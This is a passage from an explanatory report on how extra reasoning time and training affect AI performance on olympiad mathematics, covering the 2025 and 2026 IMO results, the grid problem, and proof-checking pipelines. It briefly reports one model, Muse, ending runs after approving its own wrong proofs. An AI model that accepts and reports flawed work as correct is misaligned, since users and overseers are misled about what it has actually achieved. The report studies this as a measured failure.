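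Muse also seemed to be hampered by its own earlier work. Hasan and colleagues took runs that had failed to produce a valid proof after three blocks and tested the same sketch both at the start of a fresh run and as an addition to the failed run. Muse found a proof within one block in 34 of 71 cases when it started fresh, but in only 17 of the 71 when it continued the failed run. Opus solved 20 of 48 and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 either way.

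The formula assumes that the chance of finding a strategy stays the same from block to block. This assumption fitted GPT and Opus well. For Muse, the best fit multiplied the chance of first finding a strategy by 0.69 with each block, so the chance was much lower in later blocks than in earlier ones. Muse's tendency to stop after approving a wrong proof may explain part of this. It ended 27 of its 171 sketch runs that way too.

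### Continuing an attempt or starting again

After a model has failed for k blocks, the user can either continue the run for another block or restart. Under the geometric baseline, the two options are equally good. Under the discovery–execution formula, continuing adds s(k + 1) − s(k) to the overall chance of success, and restarting adds (1 − s(k)) × s(1). In the worked example, a run that has failed for one block has a 7.9% chance of succeeding in the next, compared with 5% for the first block of a new attempt.

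The team used this comparison to choose an action for every problem after each of the first seven blocks. It then calculated the average number of solved runs lost by not taking whichever action turned out better:

| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Formula's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
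| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 | 1.38 |
| Average | 4.30 | 2.13 | 1.50 |

Most of the apparent disadvantage of always continuing comes from Muse. Without Muse, always continuing loses 2.49 runs on average and always restarting loses 2.65, nearly a tie. Choosing the better of these two policies for each model in hindsight loses 1.79, so the formula does about 0.3 of a run better than that.

Even a perfect rule would show some loss in this comparison, because the "better" action is whichever did better in a handful of runs per problem, which depends partly on luck. The test also covers only the next block, so it doesn't establish when to commit a model to another four or eight hours.

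### Other experiments with long budgets

Moalla and colleagues found an advantage for persistence in formal proof. On five open Erdős problems, a single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Reaching at least that rate with three separate attempts cost $202, although repetition reached higher success rates at larger budgets. This is roughly what the formula predicts when discovery is rare and some strategies never work. However, the comparison leaves out a sixth problem on which all sixteen attempts failed.

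*OProver* reports less favourable results for long attempts. It divided a fixed budget between repairing proofs and sampling new ones. Extra rounds of repair kept helping on four benchmarks, but on the hardest one, eight rounds worked best. If discovery is rarest on the hardest problems, the second proposition implies that longer attempts should be better there. One possible explanation is that the formal provers, like Muse, produce fewer new ideas late in an attempt.

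Nvidia's entry in the 2026 IMO had a far larger budget. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model and about 2.3 billion tokens to score 30 of 42. Each session lasted 4.5 hours, but the system had found all the proofs it submitted after 100 minutes. It had solved four problems by then, so the lack of later progress reflects its failure on problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each.

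The team let the search continue after the contest. After 8 hours and 25 minutes, it produced a better proof for problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave an unofficial 4 out of 7. That took 1.26 billion tokens, compared with 312 million for the submitted proof. Problem 3 did not improve. Two problems are too few to show whether results had stopped improving or were still improving slowly.

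On a separate set of 30 problems, doubling one version's initial attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the number with an accepted proof only from 13 to 14. Using a similar number of tokens to add 64 attempts by a differently trained version raised it to 15, and a jury of other models gave the resulting proofs a much higher total score. This suggests that one version could solve some problems that looked nearly impossible for another, so a limit measured on one model may not apply to a system that combines several.

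The harness can matter as much as the budget. On the 2026 IMO, Opus 4.8 averaged 28.0 points in Anthropic's own coding program and 34.7 in AutoFyn, which restarts the model with saved notes (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026, *AutoFyn Technical Report*). The two set-ups differed in running time, tools and the use of multiple agents, so the comparison doesn't show which difference raised the score. Still, the Opus forecasts above apply to one harness, and a different one could change both discovery and execution.

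The largest gap is between olympiad problems and research. Going from one block to eight is less than a tenfold increase, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents each used, on average, about eight times as many tokens as the longest runs here. The forecasts also depend on some early success. If no short attempt works and no sketch run finishes in its first block, the unsmoothed formula sets α to zero and predicts failure at every budget, even if the problem's threshold is just beyond the first block.

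An open problem also has no known proof to base a sketch on. Hasan and colleagues tested a partial solution by learning typical execution patterns from 38 problems and applying them to the other 19, without using the sketches for those 19. For Opus, the average error was 5.04 solved runs out of 114, compared with 6.24 for the smoothed baseline and 3.40 when the sketch runs were available. The patterns carried over to some extent, but only between problems of a similar kind and difficulty.

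## The 2025 olympiad runs and the problem none of them solved

Hasan and colleagues ran each problem many times and at several budgets, so they could compare forecasts with results. The runs that first drew wide attention to hours of reasoning don't allow that comparison, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced only one score from one budget in July 2025. Both models scored 35 of 42 points, solving the same five problems and failing the sixth.

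### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's Alexander Wei listed the conditions in the announcement. The model had two 4.5-hour sessions, with no tools or internet access. It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, and OpenAI finalized each score once all three agreed.

Google DeepMind took part officially, and Luong and Lockhart report that IMO coordinators marked Deep Think's proofs by the criteria they used for students. Deep Think wrote in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5-hour limit, and according to Willison it had no tools or internet access. But Google DeepMind gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions, which is help that students don't get. The version of Deep Think that competed was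 not the one available to the public.

The grading mattered because the gold threshold that year was exactly 35, so one lost point would have meant silver. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's team, made this point about OpenAI's unofficial marking in an interview for *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad* (Whitwam, 2025). But OpenAI published its proofs, and no source here reports an error in them. The IMO confirmed that Google DeepMind's answers were correct, but did not validate the system or the process that produced them. Only the companies' own statements support the claims that both models kept to the time limit and used no tools.

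Neither company published how many tokens or parallel threads it used, or the cost. The time limit doesn't narrow these down much. Nvidia's 2026 entry kept to the same limit, and Moshkov and colleagues put its computing at about 4,800 GPU-hours, or an average of roughly 530 chips over the nine hours. It generated 2.3 billion tokens, about 1,400 times as many as a single chain would produce in that time at 50 tokens a second.

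Terence Tao raised a similar concern that July, listing changes to the format that would raise a student team's score without making the students any better, such as giving them days instead of hours, letting them share notes, or submitting only the best of several solutions. The two companies disclosed enough to rule out some of these, including internet searches, but not choosing among many attempts, and Deep Think combined several lines of reasoning by design. This makes it difficult to compare either run with human contestants and impossible to place either on a curve of accuracy against compute.

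### Epoch AI's argument that the result taught little

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 exam happened to contain almost no problems of the right difficulty. The article relies on ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Rating | How the two models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
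| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved by the route people take |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved by the route people take |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved by the route people take |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

Since 2000, only one other exam had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems were as hard as problem 6. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 USA olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. By this argument, solving problems 1 to 5 showed no new ability, and failing problem 6 ruled out only extremely fast progress. Epoch AI does credit the models with reliability, because each had only one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five proofs.

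The models on sale at the time did far worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o3 and o4-mini all fell short of a bronze medal. Epoch AI argues, however, that the gap was smaller than their total scores suggest. In four tries, each the best of 32 drafts as judged by the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. Other researchers soon reported gold-level scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro after adding a refinement pipeline.

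Greater reliability can raise a contest score sharply. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of five problems in one block of compute. Its chance of solving all five with one block each is 0.03%. With ten blocks each, the geometric baseline gives it an 89% chance on each problem and a 57% chance of solving all five, provided it can recognise its correct proofs. The step from below bronze to gold could therefore come from a gradual rise in the solve rate with more compute, without any new ability.

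Problem 1 is the weak point in Epoch AI's argument. It was the easiest problem for people, but no publicly available model solved it in tests by MathArena, a project that runs models on new contests. The problem involves covering a triangle of points with lines. A person can see that in any large case one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing this line leaves a smaller case of the same problem. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove the same step. Epoch AI guesses that the models just needed more thinking time to find this algebraic proof. If so, problem 1 is the most likely of the five solved problems to have depended on long thinking, although both models also had new training.

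In *STAR-PólyaMath*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models released months after the olympiad on the 2025 paper, four times each, and had former medallists and mathematics doctoral students mark the proofs. Without any added harness, GPT-5.4 averaged 33 points, GPT-5.5 about 30 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 13. None averaged 35, the equivalent of solving five of the six problems, even though the problems had been public for months. This supports Epoch AI's view that reliability was the real achievement, but it also suggests that the achievement was bigger than "we didn't learn much" implies.

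### The grid problem

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025×2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles may differ in size but can't overlap.

The obvious arrangement leaves the holes along the diagonal. In a grid with n rows, this takes n − 1 strips above the diagonal and n − 1 below it, or 2n − 2 in total. For n = 2025 that is 4,048. A 4×4 grid is enough to show that the diagonal isn't the best choice. In the diagrams below, dots are holes and each letter is one tile:

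```
Diagonal: 6 tiles      Pinwheel: 5 tiles

   .  A  A  A             A  .  B  B
   D  .  B  B             A  C  C  .
   D  E  .  C             .  C  C  D
   D  E  F  .             E  E  .  D
```

Moving the holes away from the diagonal makes room for a 2×2 tile in the middle. The same pattern works for any grid whose side is a perfect square, n = k². It uses (k − 1)² square tiles, each k cells wide, and 4(k − 1) tiles along the edges. A 9×9 grid takes 4 + 8 = 12 tiles instead of 16. Since 2025 is 45², the full grid takes 44² + 4 × 44 = 1,936 + 176 = 2,112 tiles, a little over half the obvious answer.

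A full solution also has to prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. *Vibe Reasoning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which is to mark cells so that no tile can cover two of them. Any covering then needs at least as many tiles as there are marked cells. To find enough cells, we list the column of the hole in each row, which gives 2, 4, 1, 3 for the pinwheel. Let a be the length of the longest increasing sequence we can get by crossing out some of these numbers, and b the length of the longest decreasing one. We can then mark n + a + b − 3 cells.

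On the diagonal, a is n and b is 1, so the count is 2n − 2, the same as the number of strips. For the pinwheel, a and b are both 2, and the count is 4 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 5. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres guarantees that a × b is at least n for every arrangement of holes. So a + b is at least 2√n, and every covering needs at least n + 2√n − 3 tiles. For n = 2025 that is 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112, which matches the construction.

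Small cases can mislead even a careful solver. For grids with sides from 2 to 8, the minimum is 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11, which fits the formula GPT-5 proposed in the *Vibe Reasoning* experiments, (3n − 1)/2 rounded down. The formula first fails at n = 9, where it gives 13 instead of 12, and it would give 3,037 for the full grid. Exhaustive computer search becomes impractical at around n = 16, so even a solver with code sees few cases that show the true pattern.

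Contestants also found the problem very hard. Willison reports that six of the 630 who took part got all seven points and 55 others got at least one. The remaining 569, or 90%, scored zero.

### How the systems failed

Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician on Google DeepMind's team, told Whitwam that Deep Think started from a false hypothesis and could not recover. According to the article, the hypothesis was that the answer is at least 10. That is true for the full grid, so Jung may have meant a small case, such as the 6×6 grid, where the diagonal arrangement needs 10 tiles and the best one needs 8. Whichever case he meant, Deep Think was trying to prove something false, so spending more time on the proof would not have helped.

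Wei wrote that OpenAI's model, by contrast, produced no solution to problem 6 and "knew" that it didn't have a correct one. Epoch AI finds this plausible, because language models judge olympiad proofs fairly well. A model that can detect that it has no correct proof could spend more hours on a new approach instead of stopping at a wrong one. However, OpenAI did not publish the model's reasoning on the problem, so Wei's description is the only evidence.

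Harmonic, which builds formal provers, reported solving the same five problems and failing on the same one. According to *Aristotle* (2025), which describes its system, the prover could start searching only after a language model had proposed an answer to put into the formal statement. If every proposed answer to problem 6 was wrong, the prover had no true statement to prove, and no amount of searching would have produced a proof.

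Later models also wrongly settled on the diagonal. When Wu and Zhang's team gave the problem to GPT-5 without guidance in 2025, it confidently answered 4,048. The system in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, from May 2026, scored 0 out of 7 with a false proof that the diagonal is as good as any other arrangement. The proof reordered the columns, moving the tiles with them, until the holes lay on the diagonal. But reordering can split tiles. In the pinwheel, it sends the two halves of the central square to opposite edges of the grid.

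*QED-Nano* (2026) reports a score of zero on problem 6 for a small proof-writing model, both with and without an agent harness. *ComBench* (June 2026), a set of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, lists problem 6 as unsolved by every model it tested. Problems that ask whether something exists or how to construct it were consistently the hardest for the leading models in *ComBench*, which may help explain the failures on problem 6. Counting and graph theory problems were easier.

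### Whether hours of failure imply a flat curve

Two failed runs are very weak evidence about a success rate. If each model had a 20% chance of solving problem 6 in its session, both would fail 64% of the time. If the chance was 1% per session, the chance of at least one solution would be about 10% over ten sessions and 63% over a hundred. The July 2025 result is consistent with either success rate, and with a rate of zero.

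Jung's account suggests another possibility, that the curve is flat for a single run but not for repeated runs. Suppose that 5% of runs begin with a useful idea and succeed, while the rest begin with a false hypothesis and never drop it. Extending a run from four hours to forty would then not help, but twenty fresh runs would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Parallel threads could provide those fresh starts, but only if they began with different hypotheses. Deep Think used parallel threads and still failed, perhaps because they shared the same mistake or because there were too few of them.

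Experiments with hints indicate that the difficulty lay mostly in discovering the pattern. In the sessions that Wu and colleagues published in December 2025, a person told GPT-5 to enumerate small cases with code and later suggested looking at perfect squares. GPT-5 then found the pattern and the answer, and Gemini 3 Pro proved that no arrangement does better. Neither hint contained the construction or the formula, but the one about perfect squares removed much of the search. Given that help, and the several failed sessions and more than 24,000 lines of logs that preceded the success, it's hard to call this a solution by the models alone.

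By May 2026 a system had solved the problem without a person steering it. Wu and colleagues ran three copies of GPT-5.5, one to write the solution, one to check it, and one to record failed plans and decide when to abandon the current one. The successful run took 8 hours and 18 minutes, while the contest allows 4.5 hours for three problems. The system also used code, which the 2025 entrants could not do.

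This run also began with a false hypothesis. The system spent part of the time trying to prove that at least 2,700 tiles are needed, until it found a covering with 2,112 and a program confirmed it. The supervising copy then dropped the plan and barred later plans from aiming for any lower bound above 2,112. The system went back to an earlier step twelve times and replaced its whole plan twice before it had a proof.

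The system averaged 88.69% over four runs of the whole exam, or 149 of 168 points. Problems 1 to 5 can account for at most 140 of those, so the system earned at least 9 of the 28 possible points on problem 6. Nine points could be one full solution and 2 points of partial credit.

The problem was hard but solvable for GPT-5.5 with this harness. The 2025 failures therefore seem more likely to reflect a low success rate than an absolute limit on language models. The 2026 result doesn't show that either 2025 model would have succeeded with another four hours, because the 2026 run also had a newer model, code and a supervisor. Testing that would require OpenAI or Google DeepMind to rerun its 2025 model many times with several time limits.

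### The 2026 olympiad

AI systems have since solved the problem that none of them solved in July 2025, and they have also scored higher in the contest itself. Contestants sat the 2026 papers in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, according to Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). RedNote and Huawei announced that month that their systems, dots-note-3.0 and Celia, had both scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

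According to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time limit. RedNote added that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers received its solutions for grading. The article doesn't give the length of the limit, but Nvidia's official entry had the usual 4.5 hours per session.

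The gold threshold fell from 35 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. Since the share of contestants who win gold is roughly fixed, the lower threshold means that students found the 2026 paper harder overall, so an easy paper doesn't explain the perfect scores. The harder paper also made the 2026 contest a better test by Epoch AI's standard, because it separated the entrants. Nvidia's system scored 30, one point above the gold threshold.

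The compute Nvidia's run needed varied widely by problem. The accepted proof of problem 1 was ready after 5.6 million tokens, while problem 2 took 227 million, about 40 times as many. Moshkov and colleagues found that their internal checker and a separate jury of three other companies' models each scored the run at about 32 points in total. Both gave credit on problems 3 and 6 that the official graders did not.

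The published reports give scores but no token counts, so we can't tell how much of RedNote's and Huawei's success came from longer thinking. Chen reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of the three models in its family, so RedNote, at least, didn't need its largest model.

Unofficial tests on the same exam gave similar but not fully consistent results. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 points. But *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) found that Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, solved four of the six problems in a standard coding program, and all six only when a harness reviewed and revised its work over several sessions.

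## How much of the gain came from training and how much from time

The highest AI score at the olympiad rose from 35 points in 2025 to 42 in 2026. Developers had trained new models in the meantime and may also have let them think for longer, so the rise alone doesn't show whether training or time produced it.

The effects of training and time were already hard to separate in the first reasoning models. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning phase (the reinforcement learning that follows general training) as for o1's four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. Training also changes how much a model writes. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with its extended thinking mode off.

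Running one model at two time budgets measures the effect of time, while running two models at the same budget measures the effect of training, together with anything else the developer changed, such as the model's size. Splitting a gain between training and time takes at least three scores, and checking the split takes a fourth. The four scores come from running the old and new models at both a small and a large budget. Developers often publish only two of them, the old model's score on a small budget and the new model's score on a large one.

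### Two versions of Deep Think

Google came close to a clean comparison in August 2025, when it released Deep Think to paying subscribers. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* calls the released model a "variation" of the one that won gold at the olympiad. The gold-level model took hours on complex problems, while the released one was faster and reached bronze level on the same exam in Google's internal evaluation. Bronze required 19 points that year, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*, so the two versions could have been up to 16 points apart.

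Six problems give only a rough measure of the gap. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested the two versions and Google's standard model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on larger sets of olympiad-style problems. Human experts marked the proofs, and a program checked the short answers.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Released Deep Think | Competition Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
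| 2025 olympiad | 31.5% | Bronze level | 83.3% (35 of 42) |
| 400 short-answer problems | 68.2% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| 30 basic proof problems | 55.2% | 83.8% | 89.0% |
| 30 advanced proof problems | 17.6% | 37.6% | 65.7% |

The two Deep Think versions differed by only 5 percentage points on the basic proofs but by 28 on the advanced ones. At seven marks per problem, 28 percentage points is about 59 marks, or more than eight complete solutions. The gap was just as wide on the 18 advanced problems that olympiad medallists wrote for the test (31.7% and 61.1%), so memory of published solutions doesn't explain it.

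A gap that widens on hard problems could come from more time or better training. Either should help less on easy problems, because a model that already solves them has little room to improve.

The curated solutions and olympiad tips given to the competition version could also have helped. Vinay Ramasesh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that a Deep Think system without olympiad material or special instructions also won gold with the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. The extra help is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between bronze and gold. It may still have had a small effect, since both systems could solve the same five problems but differ in how reliably they do so.

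This leaves time and whatever "variation" covers as possible explanations for the gap. If Google gave the same trained model less time, then time accounts for all 28 points. If Google retrained the model to answer faster, some of the gap came from training. The released version could also run code and search the web in the app, which should have narrowed the gap if it affected the evaluation at all.

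Later evidence makes the first reading plausible. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran the July 2025 version on the same 30 advanced problems with a range of compute budgets. Its score rose substantially as compute increased by orders of magnitude. Cutting the budget could therefore lower the score substantially, even with the same model.

### Released and competition models from other developers

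OpenAI's releases don't provide a similar pair to compare. In a post reproduced in Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think Achieves Gold at International Math Olympiad*, Alexander Wei said the company's gold-level system was an experimental research model, separate from GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release. GPT-5 scored 20.0% on the 30 advanced proof problems, but Luong and colleagues had no score for the experimental model. The two models could have differed in training, budget, or both.

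OpenAI's result probably didn't come from special preparation. The Decoder reports that OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin said the company had given its model no olympiad-specific context.

By July 2026, released models could match the best competition scores. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a post from a company that makes a coding tool, lists the best score and the price for several models on that year's paper:

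| Model | Best score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |

Sol scored the maximum of 42, the same as the official scores of RedNote's and Huawei's systems. Since no system can score higher, we can't tell from this exam whether those competition systems were still stronger than the released models.

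Higher spending did not reliably bring higher scores in this table. GLM 5.2 cost about 20 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash and scored nine points lower. Nvidia's official entry also scored 30 on the same exam, using about 4,800 GPU-hours. Even at $1 per GPU-hour, that would cost around 40,000 times as much as the DeepSeek run. Cline lists best scores, which leave out weaker attempts, and the official graders may have been stricter. Still, the differences are so large that we can learn almost nothing about how extra time affects any one model by comparing models from different developers.

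### What reasoning was worth in training compute

About a year after o1 appeared, Epoch AI asked how much more general training an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. It called this amount the compute-equivalent gain.

Epoch AI took models from one family that don't use the reasoning method, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their benchmark scores against training compute. It then found the training compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute used to train the ordinary model. By this method, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to do as well as o1 on the GPQA Diamond science questions.

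Other pairs of models and other tests, including contest mathematics, gave a central estimate of around 10, within a range of 1 to 100 for the Claude models. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. By this measure, reasoning improved the models with very little extra training compute, but it moved much of the computation to test time.

Epoch AI then tried to separate the two parts of the gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so the comparison has three steps:

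- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before reasoning training
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on

Training and longer output contributed about equally. The gains multiply, so splitting a tenfold gain evenly gives a factor of about 3.2 from each.

This even split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Epoch AI considers plausible but can't confirm. The newer model also wrote two to three times as much as the older one with extended thinking off, so some of the half credited to training came from longer output. Turning extended thinking on multiplied output by another 10 to 20, and a different increase would have changed the size of the other half.

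Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no extended thinking mode, so nobody could measure the fourth score, which would have shown what the longer budget did before the training. The "Wait" experiments suggest that forcing a model to write more is a poor substitute for extended thinking. If reasoning training is what makes long output useful, then part of the gain needs both the training and the time, and crediting that part to either one is arbitrary.

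### A split with all four scores

The experiment by Hasan and colleagues supplies all four scores for two OpenAI models. On the 35 problems in AOBench, with three runs per problem, each model had 105 runs at each budget. The numbers of successful runs were:

| | 200,000 tokens | 600,000 tokens | Gain from more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 60 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 93 | 10 |
| Gain from the newer model | 42 | 33 | |

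The 200,000-token counts come from separate short runs, and the 600,000-token counts come from the third checkpoint of longer runs. Combining them is reasonable for these models because each performed almost the same at the start of a long run as in a short one. Across all 57 problems in the experiment, the success rates at the start of long runs and in short runs differed by 1.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.1 for GPT-5.5.

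Going from GPT-5.4 with 200,000 tokens to GPT-5.5 with 600,000 adds 52 successful runs. The newer model's share of that gain depends on which change we make first. If we change the model first and keep the budget at 200,000 tokens, the newer model adds 42 runs and the extra time then adds 10, so the model accounts for 81% of the gain. If we raise the budget first and keep GPT-5.4, the extra time adds 19 runs and the newer model then adds 33, so the model accounts for 63%.

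Both calculations are correct. They differ by nine runs because extra time helps GPT-5.4 more than it helps GPT-5.5, which had only 22 failures left to fix. Either change alone would have fixed some of the same failed runs, and whichever is counted first gets the credit for them. Averaging the two orders attributes 72% of the gain to the model and 28% to time, but the average is a convention and doesn't remove the overlap.

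The disagreement nearly disappears if the gains are measured in odds, meaning the number of successes divided by the number of failures. For GPT-5.4 at the smaller budget, the odds were 41/64, or 0.64. Tripling the budget multiplied the odds by 2.1 for both models. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 multiplied them by 5.9 at the smaller budget and 5.8 at the larger one. So in this case the order matters mainly because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The close match between these factors is partly luck, though. GPT-5.5 failed only 12 times at the larger budget, and four more failures would have reduced the effect of tripling its budget from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5.

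On any scale, the 72% depends on which budgets and models are compared, so it can't be generalized to AI progress as a whole. A larger increase in the token budget would probably have raised the share due to time, and a bigger gap between the models would have raised the share due to training. The token budget also doesn't exactly fix the amount of computing, since GPT-5.5 may use more or fewer operations per token than GPT-5.4.

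It may be more useful to estimate how much compute the older model would need to catch up, because that avoids having to divide the gain between training and time. If each further tripling of tokens kept doubling GPT-5.4's odds of success, it would match GPT-5.5's short-run result with about 14 times as many tokens, or 2.9 million. This is an extrapolation, since the longest run in the experiment used fewer tokens than that.

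### A hundredfold saving in six months

Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this kind of measurement with much larger changes in budget. They compared the July 2025 and January 2026 versions of Deep Think on the 30 advanced proof problems, using the system's parallel threads to vary the compute. They ran each version once per problem at each budget, without tools, and human experts graded the proofs.

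The January version needed about a hundredth of the compute to reach the same score as the competition version. At its largest compute budgets, it scored up to 90%, compared with the competition version's 65.7%, according to Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*.

A hundredfold reduction in compute in six months is far faster than the five- to tenfold yearly fall in cost that Epoch AI has estimated for AI in general. One reason is that when scores rise slowly with compute, a moderate improvement in score corresponds to a very large reduction in compute. If a score rises 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores 24 points higher at every budget needs only a hundredth of the compute to reach the same score. At that rate, solving one more problem out of 30 would look like a reduction in compute of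 nearly half.

The 30 problems may also make the newer version look better than it is. Google DeepMind had used them while preparing for the 2025 olympiad, so its researchers knew them well. The set also includes modified problems from the 2024 olympiad, which the January version might have seen in training. Training in the narrow sense may account for only part of the saving, because Feng and colleagues credit "novel technical improvements" as well as a stronger model.

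The comparison is still evidence against longer thinking time as the main reason for the progress after July 2025. At equal compute, the January version's results were well above the older version's curve. They would have fallen on that curve if the newer version had improved only by thinking for longer. Time still mattered, though, because the January version improved a great deal when it was given more compute.

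Feng and colleagues also report that the gains from compute on these problems eventually levelled off. If the July version had reached its limit, more time would never have taken it to 90%, and the improvement beyond that limit came from the new version. However, with one run on each of 30 problems, a plateau is hard to distinguish from a slow rise, because each problem accounts for more than three percentage points.

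The January version also solved problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, a grid problem that the July version had failed to solve. Feng and colleagues used what they call "extreme scale", so the solution came from both a new model and a very large amount of compute. They caution that the problem had been public for six months. On the 2024 olympiad, the same version solved problem 3 with a minor mistake and problem 5 completely, at 128 and 256 times the basic unit of compute.

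Results were less encouraging on FutureMath Basic, an internal set of harder, PhD-level exercises. The January version scored 0% with the least compute and about 38% with the most. At intermediate amounts of compute, its score reached 30% and then fell, which is not surprising with one run per problem. Mathematicians who read the answers found that errors and invented facts made the model less effective at the longer reasoning that research requires. Feng and colleagues concluded that more compute at test time would not be enough for research mathematics.

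Aletheia is a system built around Deep Think. One part writes a solution, another looks for faults, and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the system reaches a preset limit. Using the same underlying model, Aletheia scored 95.1% on the advanced proof problems and about 46% on the PhD-level exercises. Both scores beat Deep Think's best, even when Deep Think had a larger budget. The comparison of budgets is approximate because Aletheia sets its own number of rounds.

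Aletheia's lead over Deep Think did not come mainly from a better-trained model or a longer run, so it can't simply be split between training and time. Part of its advantage came from selectively stopping without an answer. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct.

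## How checking and rewriting lifted public models to gold scores

Aletheia's loop of writing, checking and revising had a simpler forerunner that anyone could run. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built such a loop around commercially available models. They reported complete proofs of five of the six 2025 olympiad problems, the same number that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's unreleased models had solved. They did no training, so the gain came entirely from how the program used the models.

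### The loop, step by step

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model they tried, could think for at most 32,768 tokens per request, or about 11 minutes at 50 tokens a second. First drafts almost always used up this allowance, and most were poor. The pipeline therefore makes a series of separate requests to the same model:

1. The model drafts a proof. The prompt stresses rigour and tells the model to report partial results instead of guessing.
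2. The model reviews and improves its draft, with a fresh allowance of tokens.
3. Under a different prompt, the model acts as a verifier. It goes through the proof step by step and lists the faults without trying to fix them. The list separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.
4. In an optional step, the model rereads the list and deletes complaints that were mistaken.
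5. The model corrects the proof using the list, and the program sends the new version back to step 3.
6. The program accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, and discards an attempt that keeps failing.

Luong and colleagues later ran the published code and described its settings. The program makes 100 runs in parallel. Each run has at most 30 rounds of checking and fixing, and stops early if it fails ten checks in a row. If every request used its full token allowance, one run would use about 2 million tokens and take about 11 hours at 50 tokens a second, and 100 runs would use about 200 million tokens. Most runs presumably stop well before that.

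### Five problems with three different models

The baseline comes from MathArena, which had each model write 32 proofs per problem and pick the best one for people to grade.

| Model | Best of 32 drafts | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The Decoder gives the Gemini figure as 31.5%. Huang and Yang report a score of about 85.7% for the pipeline, which would be 36 of 42 points, but five complete proofs earn 35 points, or 83.3%. Their evidence is the proofs, which they published in full.

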